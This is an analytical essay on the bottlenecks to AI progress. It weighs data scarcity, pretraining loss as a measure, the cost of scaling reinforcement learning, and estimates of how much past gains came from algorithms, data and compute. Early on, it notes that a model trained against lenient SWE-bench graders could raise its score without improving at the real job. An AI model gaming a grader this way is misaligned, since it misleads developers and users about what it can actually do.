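Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the data for most skills does not exist today. AI models become good at what they can practice, he says, and AI companies have nothing for them to practice on in most kinds of work. He doubts that better algorithms can fix this, because a model that learns ten times more from each example still learns nothing if there are no examples.

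Reed argues that the web has plenty of text describing most jobs but little record of people doing them. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He says Claude can write convincingly about Dominion, a popular board game with plenty of strategy advice online, but doesn't play it very well. Programming is an exception because code is itself text, so the web contains the work as well as discussion of it. The web has no comparable record of people negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company.

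Simulation could supply practice, but only if a developer can tell a good result from a bad one. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model trained against such a grader could keep improving its score without getting much better at the job. The essay's title refers to this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

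Some information also doesn't exist until people act. A company finds out whether customers want a product by offering it to them, and no simulator can provide the answer beforehand. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which will be slow and expensive.

### Whether a better learner would need the missing data

Forethought replies that a trained network and the algorithm that trained it are different things. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory. A learning algorithm that researchers develop on computer tasks could therefore work in a hospital or a factory, even if a network trained on computer tasks would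 not.

Some of these examples support the reply better than others. AlphaZero had unlimited games with a clear winner, which is the kind of practice Reed says most jobs lack. Transformers needed large image collections before they could recognize images. Both cases show that a method can work in a new field if the data is there, but of these examples only people show that a learner can manage with little data.

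But the human example also weakens Reed's argument. New employees learn their particular job by doing it. A model that learned as efficiently would still need some practice, but a few weeks might be enough. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one job could record about 300 years of experience in four months. That would be ample for a learner as efficient as a person, though employers may refuse to share the recordings. Better sample efficiency can't remove the need for real-world data, but it could make the shortage much less serious.

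Reed also doubts that researchers in a data center could design a model that learns continually after deployment, because they wouldn't have varied enough problems to test it on. Forethought thinks they would have enough variety. Researchers could develop the algorithm on programming and mathematics, then see whether it also learns World of Warcraft, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. The remaining disagreement is whether success on very different computer tasks predicts success at tasks away from a computer. An experiment could help settle that, but it would need the efficient learner, which nobody has built yet.

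### What more data would do now

Reed's description is largely right for today's models. Forethought accepts that skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly. If that continues, it thinks automating AI research could require separate training data for most parts of a researcher's work, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens. The web has a lot of code but little that shows how a good researcher chooses an experiment. A developer who wants a model to learn that skill next year has good reason to collect examples.

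Better data may also become harder to make. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring the training data closer to the best human work. Forethought argues that to go further, AI systems will have to produce better examples than people can, by thinking for longer or through RL. It expects this to slow progress but not stop it. In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms, including new attention designs and an optimizer called Muon, had begun to contribute more. He thought that trend might continue as the easy gains from data ran out.

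Past gains show only what better data did for learners that need a great deal of it, so they can't settle whether data is still the bottleneck. More data is a fairly dependable way to add a skill when developers can write the tasks and check the results. A better learning algorithm could add many skills at once, but nobody knows how long it would take to find one. Data is therefore the more likely bottleneck for particular skills in the near term. Whether it also limits general ability depends partly on how far current methods can go with more compute.

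## The case that scaling known methods is enough

Proponents of scaling think that developers mainly need to do more pretraining and RL on bigger computers, and that neither a shortage of data nor a missing learning algorithm is stopping progress. If they are right, compute is the bottleneck.

The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Companies rarely share these figures because competitors can use them to judge how far along a developer is. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities appear mainly because pretraining loss keeps falling.

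### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. To calculate it, researchers run a model over text that it did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each correct next token:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ log p(correct token)

T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and a model that gave each one 50% would score 0.69 using natural logarithms, the usual convention.

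OpenAI draws its test text from its own codebase and keeps that text out of the training data. The table converts three of the published values into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the model could do, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
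| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A model from 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | Settle open problems in mathematics |

A rise from 40% to 47% makes a large difference over a whole passage because it compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens, the 2026 model gives the correct text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 does, assuming both models split the text into the same tokens.

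OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began when the company switched to the model at 0.76. OpenAI published several of its models' proofs that autumn. One, announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Another concerned the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that the number is about n^2.25, while many researchers had expected n^2.

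The second proof is evidence against the idea that language models can only imitate experts, because many of the experts expected a different answer. It also means that current models can do original work despite whatever they lack. But mathematics is the field where a program can most easily check an answer, so RL should work best there.

It is harder to show that the lower loss caused the breakthroughs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that everything about these models keeps improving at once, so loss and mathematical ability would improve together even if neither caused the other. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

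### Weaknesses of loss as a measure

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The first is that companies can't easily compare their results, because they use different test text, different mixtures of training data and different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Microsoft could compare its results with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use the same test text. Its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies could instead report loss per byte of text, which would not depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

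Tokenizers may even distort comparisons among OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and OpenAI would have made more progress in pretraining around 2024 than the published figures show.

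The loss also depends on the choice of test text. A developer who adds more code to the training data will lower the loss on a codebase, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Pachocki grants that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The training data of recent models could have the opposite effect and make them look better on code, so some of the fall in OpenAI's loss may come from a change in the data.

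The second weakness is that no one cares about predicting tokens for its own sake. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. A low loss can also mislead, because a model has to predict people's mistakes to predict human writing well. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say a low loss does not prove that a model is accurate.

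Third, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test text, which is the E in the scaling law. As models approach it, the loss will fall more slowly, although Pachocki expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

The last weakness matters most here because loss measures only pretraining and leaves out what a model gains afterwards from RL and from reasoning at length before it answers.

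### Large gains with almost no change in loss

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, yet GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes the same point with numbers. It includes Anthropic's own loss curve and discusses Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the model then learns through RL to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant, which the pretraining loss doesn't measure.

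Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

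GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed a similar pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. RL can't explain all of the difference, because o3 also uses more compute on each answer. The two effects are hard to separate, since RL teaches a model to use the extra compute well.

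Other data support the view that reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, a gain of 22 points would have taken more than three and a half years, whereas o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

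The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, about two, only in late 2025. Each company improved at one roughly constant rate before its speed-up and another after it. He suggests the timing differed because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were still poor.

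If nostalgebraist is right, the history supports the scaling position only in part. The steady gains after each change fit the idea that developers can keep getting gains from a method they already have. But the doubling came from a method that language-model developers weren't using at scale in 2023. Scaling known methods that year would have meant scaling pretraining, and OpenAI's pretraining loss then hardly changed for almost three years.

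Pretraining still affects how well RL works. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow cites open-source experiments in which RL worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company scaled up its early models because smaller ones weren't smart enough to benefit from RL on human feedback. How much more pretraining developers need is unclear. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further RL and fine-tuning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If that happened, it would strongly support the view that scaling known methods is enough.

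### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly after the long plateau. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

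Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is a product of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, because all the models are tested on the same text, and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. The small size therefore wouldn't easily produce a sudden bend in 2026, although a change in tokenizer or in the share of code in the training data might.

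Anthropic's loss curve gives some reassurance because it comes from another company's models and measurements. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. So loss has probably fallen a lot recently, even if not by exactly a factor of seven.

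OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. It does not say how much came from compute, data or algorithms. Its explanation gives some support to the case for scaling, because of the investment in compute, and to the case for algorithms, because of the research. The research probably included work on data as well, so people who think data is the bottleneck can also claim part of the result.

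The LessWrong user gw gives the most detailed ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. The bend in METR's graph falls at about the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained larger models on computers it already had.

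This account fits the scaling position fairly well, since it needs no new kind of learning. It also means the rapid fall in loss may not last. A company can use two years of saved-up research and spare compute only once. After that, its models' loss should fall as fast as new research and new chips allow.

Anthropic's compute figures make raw scale look less important. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of these Claude models therefore used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 but are far more capable, so Anthropic must have learned to get much more out of each operation.

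Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors. The slide plots the company's "compute multiplier" (another name for compute-equivalent gain) for pretraining on code from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, reads it as evidence that algorithms are improving at an accelerating rate.

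The slide is weaker evidence than Coxon suggests. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the positions of the points as approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT called the slide literally empty of content, and a former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote is standard legal language. Even an accurate multiplier wouldn't show whether a gain came from better algorithms or better data, since both reduce the compute a developer needs.

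### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord objects more broadly to relying on RL because it extracts very little information from each attempt. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-4 among about 100,000, so seeing the next token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers this to about 11 bits. A model that already predicts well has less left to learn, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token.

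In the simplest form of RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. One yes-or-no result carries at most 1 bit. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries 0.08 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. At a loss of 0.76 nats per token, pretraining on 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would provide about 11,000 bits.

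That comparison exaggerates the gap in useful learning. Many of the 11,000 bits concern arbitrary details, such as what a programmer named a variable, and learning them does little to improve the model. The single bit from RL indicates whether a whole line of reasoning worked. RL also builds on abilities the model already has from pretraining, so it may need only enough information to favor the good ones. o3's score shows that an inefficient method can still bring large gains.

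Ord's other argument concerns how quickly the compute needed for those gains grows. *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, one plotting its score against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used when answering. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, and in both the score rises in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the line for RL is only about half as steep, so matching the gain from x times more compute for answering would take x² times more compute for RL. For example, matching the gain from 100 times more compute for answering would take 10,000 times more for RL.

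Users pay for longer reasoning every time a model answers, whereas a developer pays for RL once. Developers can reduce this recurring cost by training later models on the best answers from long reasoning, so that those models need less time to reach such answers.

RL was easy to scale at first because it used a small part of the training compute. Increasing RL tenfold raises total compute by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times larger if RL starts at half. The fast gains from early reasoning models therefore can't continue for long without much larger increases in total compute, unless RL becomes more efficient.

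Developers can respond by switching to whichever method currently gives the best return, so a limit on one method need not stop overall progress. OpenAI seems to have done this, getting most of its gains from RL while pretraining stalled and then improving pretraining again in 2026. But Ord's graphs are evidence against the simplest version of the scaling position, that developers need only more compute. If each further gain requires multiplying the compute, a method that learned more from every attempt could soon be worth more than another large computer.

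Scaling RL also depends on having tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that its evidence for a speed-up comes largely from mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The proofs of 2026 have the same limitation because they also come from mathematics.

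## How much past progress came from algorithms, data and scale

All three positions depend on claims about past progress, which researchers have tried to check. Some fit a formula to the results of published models. Others train models with old and new methods and compare the results. Their estimates of how fast software has improved range from less than 2-fold to 10-fold a year, and much of the disagreement comes from what they chose to compare.

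### A formula fitted to 231 models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate that later work responds to. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, training data and publication date they knew, along with each model's loss on standard test texts from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They then rewrote the scaling law so that every weight and every token becomes more useful as the years pass:

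L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the time in years since a starting date, and a and b are yearly rates of improvement. With b = 0.7, for instance, a model would learn as much from one token as it would have from two the year before. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models they had left out of the fit.

Their preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, the figure that later studies try to explain. (Some of them quote it for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.)

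Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Since gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit on a log scale, where two tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain. Compute then accounted for 58% of the combined increase and better software for 42%. The researchers also compared pairs of models and averaged the contribution of each change. Epoch AI's summary of that analysis attributes 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and training data, and 5–40% to new algorithms.

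The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so it is weaker evidence for the scaling position than it looks. A token can become more useful because the algorithm learns more from it or because the text is better, and the formula doesn't separate these two effects. The formula therefore measures software progress in pretraining, although the paper's title uses the word "algorithmic".

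The formula also assumes that everyone has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would put Anthropic, xAI and university researchers on the same level. Developers also decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress. If better methods instead lead developers to use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

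Whitfill also offers a first guess at the size of the error. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The formula divides the yearly improvement by β to get the rate of progress, so a β nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. With the larger β, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Because the rate compounds, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

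But the two values of β aren't really comparable, because Ho and colleagues left out E, the part of the loss that no training removes. Doubling the data can remove a large share of the avoidable error and still lower the total loss by only a few percent, so an exponent fitted to the total loss comes out small. The measured yearly improvement shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two stays about right. Ho and colleagues say that including E doesn't change their halving time in practice. Whitfill accepts that the two values could differ for many other reasons. The objection about selection still stands, but nobody knows the size of the error or even its direction.

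### Rebuilding the old models

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

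Most of the components mattered little. The modern way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44 over the original one, and a newer activation function, which sets how each unit responds to its inputs, saved a factor of 1.17. The standard optimizer, AdamW, saved a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady size. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each weight adjustment, made less than a 5% difference.

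The researchers also compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network language modelers mostly used before 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can access earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency 21.7 times that of the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

The parts of a modern Transformer seem to suit each other. A Model T engine in a modern car might run worse than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding up published claims about individual techniques exaggerates progress in the same way.

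Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain at this scale, even with generous allowances for things they did not test. They took estimates from other papers of a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their weights for each token), a threefold gain from better datasets and a 1.6-fold gain from better tokenizers. Their total came to about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

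### Gains that grow with scale

The missing gains may appear only in larger models. If each method traces a falling straight line on a graph of loss against compute, with both on log scales, some improvements shift the whole line to the left. These save the same factor of compute, say twofold, for a tiny model and a huge one. Others make the line steeper, so their advantage grows with compute.

To see which kind the Transformer was, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million weights on web text and fitted this formula to each:

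L − 1.9 = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so its scaling line is almost parallel to the modern one's.

Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer that uses compute C. The Transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two, therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The advantage did grow within the range tested, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

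Another change became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues published a scaling law and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance between network size and training data with Chinchilla. The older advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted more and more as training runs grew.

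Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

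The first two changes account for 88% of the gain. But at 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years. Developers who train with little compute have therefore gained far less from the same improvements.

Most of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues found may have come from one algorithm, the Transformer, becoming more valuable as compute grew. In their formula, the Transformer's gain was about sevenfold at almost any scale. But the Transformer pulled further ahead of older designs as developers built larger models, and this growing lead could only appear in the formula as progress over time.

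It also means that a rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Transformers with mixture of experts that grow larger every year. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, because that advantage stays at twofold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that even this understates the role of scale. It cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture of experts also grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain for a run of 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but both are well above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

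The gain from the Transformer can't be divided neutrally between algorithms and scale, because it needed both. Without the Transformer, a developer in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute, which supports the case for new algorithms. But the Transformer would have been a useful improvement far smaller than 352-fold if compute had not grown, and this supports the case for scale.

### Extrapolating from tiny models

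The 3,360-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiment had 20.5 million weights and took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, while the training runs in the table are about 100,000 times larger.

The extrapolation is so long that a small error in the slope produces a large error in the result. The two exponents differ by only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25% smaller and 25% larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to a somewhat larger run, gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The latest total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, but the range is too wide for agreement or disagreement between the two to mean much.

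The LSTM's line might also be steeper with better training settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. The right settings can make a large difference. For example, people long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

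The ranking of the changes is more reliable than the estimated size of their effects. When the researchers varied the slopes, the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data still supplied most of the gain.

### Varying the data as well

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments can't test Beren Millidge's claim in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han varied the text in a small experiment that Patel published in September 2026.

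For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a public dataset and an openly published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a much larger web crawl.

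Patel and Han then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and datasets, with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer.

They compared the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They couldn't use loss, because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. They then measured how much less compute the newer versions needed to match the OLMES score of the 2019 recipe trained on the 2019 data.

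At the largest budget, the 2025 dataset gave a 12.0-fold gain and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. That is 1.51-fold per year for data and 1.24-fold for the recipe.

Patel and Han measured the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data directly and found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years (1.57^6). Even the top of their error range, 1.65-fold a year, gives only 20-fold. Multiplying the two separate savings, 12.0 and 3.7, would suggest 44-fold.

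This is surprising at first, because they also report that the two improvements hardly affect each other. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets at one compute budget, and found that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, it is the gains in test score that add up, and the compute needed to gain a point can vary. Some invented scores show how this works.

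| Compute used by the 2019 combination | Its score |
|---|---|
| Full budget | 40 |
| 3.7 times less | 37 |
| 12 times less | 34 |
| 15 times less | 31 |

If the new recipe always adds 3 points, it can reach 40 with 3.7 times less compute, because the old combination would score 37 at that budget. New data that always adds 6 points reaches 40 with 12 times less compute. Together they add 9 points, so they reach 40 with 15 times less compute, at the budget where the old combination would score 31. The two savings would multiply to 44 only if every point required the same factor of compute, but going from 31 to 34 requires only 1.25 times more.

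The real results are noisier than this example. Patel and Han tested for additive effects at a single budget, with one training run per combination. The example shows only that additive scores are compatible with a 15-fold joint gain.

The overlap also makes it harder to divide credit between the two improvements. If the new data comes first, it saves a factor of 12 and the new recipe saves a further factor of only 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it saves a factor of 3.7 and the data saves a further factor of about 4. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe comes first. Averaging the two orders on a log scale gives data about 70% of the joint gain.

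### Would the result hold for large models?

Patel and Han's largest compute budget is about two million times smaller than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. They give several reasons why the balance between algorithms and data might change with scale.

A small model can't store much, so it benefits a great deal from carefully selected text. A large model can store more and may do better with more text of lower quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens would have to repeat what remains many times. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets but became harmful at large enough ones.

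Small experiments also miss much of the benefit of better recipes. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it let developers use more compute. Many inventions are designed to keep large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. These inventions help little or not at all in a small run that would have worked without them. Both problems suggest that the experiment overstates data's share of past progress.

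Dataset size could have the opposite effect. At about 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses some 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was large enough. A much larger run would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, while the newer collections would still have fresh text. For this reason, Patel and Han expect the Pile, a varied collection that scored worse than OpenWebText in their experiment, to overtake it eventually.

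The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile includes patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and code, which don't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test would have favored different datasets.

### How the two experiments fit together

Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain to a change of architecture, the switch to the Transformer, while Patel and Han credit data. These results are compatible. Patel and Han's earliest model, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their study starts after that switch. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and used only rough figures from other papers for its effect.

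The two experiments roughly agree where they overlap, and neither found a large gain from improving the Transformer at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that modern components made a small Transformer about 1.3 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, or 2.7 times when they compared individual training runs. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain for the recipes from 2019 to 2025.

They also measured performance differently, which affects how useful better data appears. A dataset full of educational text can raise a model's score on exam questions without making it much better at predicting a random web page. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on web text, and changing the dataset would probably have helped less by that measure than it did on OLMES.

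Most plausibly, the largest gain before 2019 came from one new architecture, the Transformer, whose value then grew with compute. After that, better data helped more than changes to the Transformer did, at least for small models answering simple questions. If so, this supports the view that data has been the main driver of recent progress, but it also means that the largest gain on record came from replacing the learning algorithm's basic design, which nobody has done at the frontier since.

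### Why some estimates are much faster

Studies that use the test scores of published models tend to find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability score and related it to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute when the methods stay the same, and b rises as the methods improve. The researchers estimated k from families of Llama models that Meta had trained at different sizes with the same data and methods, and the average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raised capability as much as using about 6 times more compute each year would have (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

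Only three model families had enough data, and the estimate depends heavily on which family's slope is used. It was 4-fold a year with Llama 2's slope and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's. The full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The method also assumes that better software shifts the line without making it steeper, but Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict this assumption.

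Anson Ho, who worked on both this paper and the 2024 one, guesses in an essay for Epoch AI that software improves about 10-fold a year across all training, including post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 |
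| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Loss, starting from an LSTM and extrapolated to 2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Test scores of small models, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | Test scores of published models |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | All training, including post-training |

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress lead to very different totals when compounded over several years. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model's methods nearly a million times as efficient. Patel and Han found a 15-fold gain over six years. The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain a factor of a million, and Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale must account for much of it.

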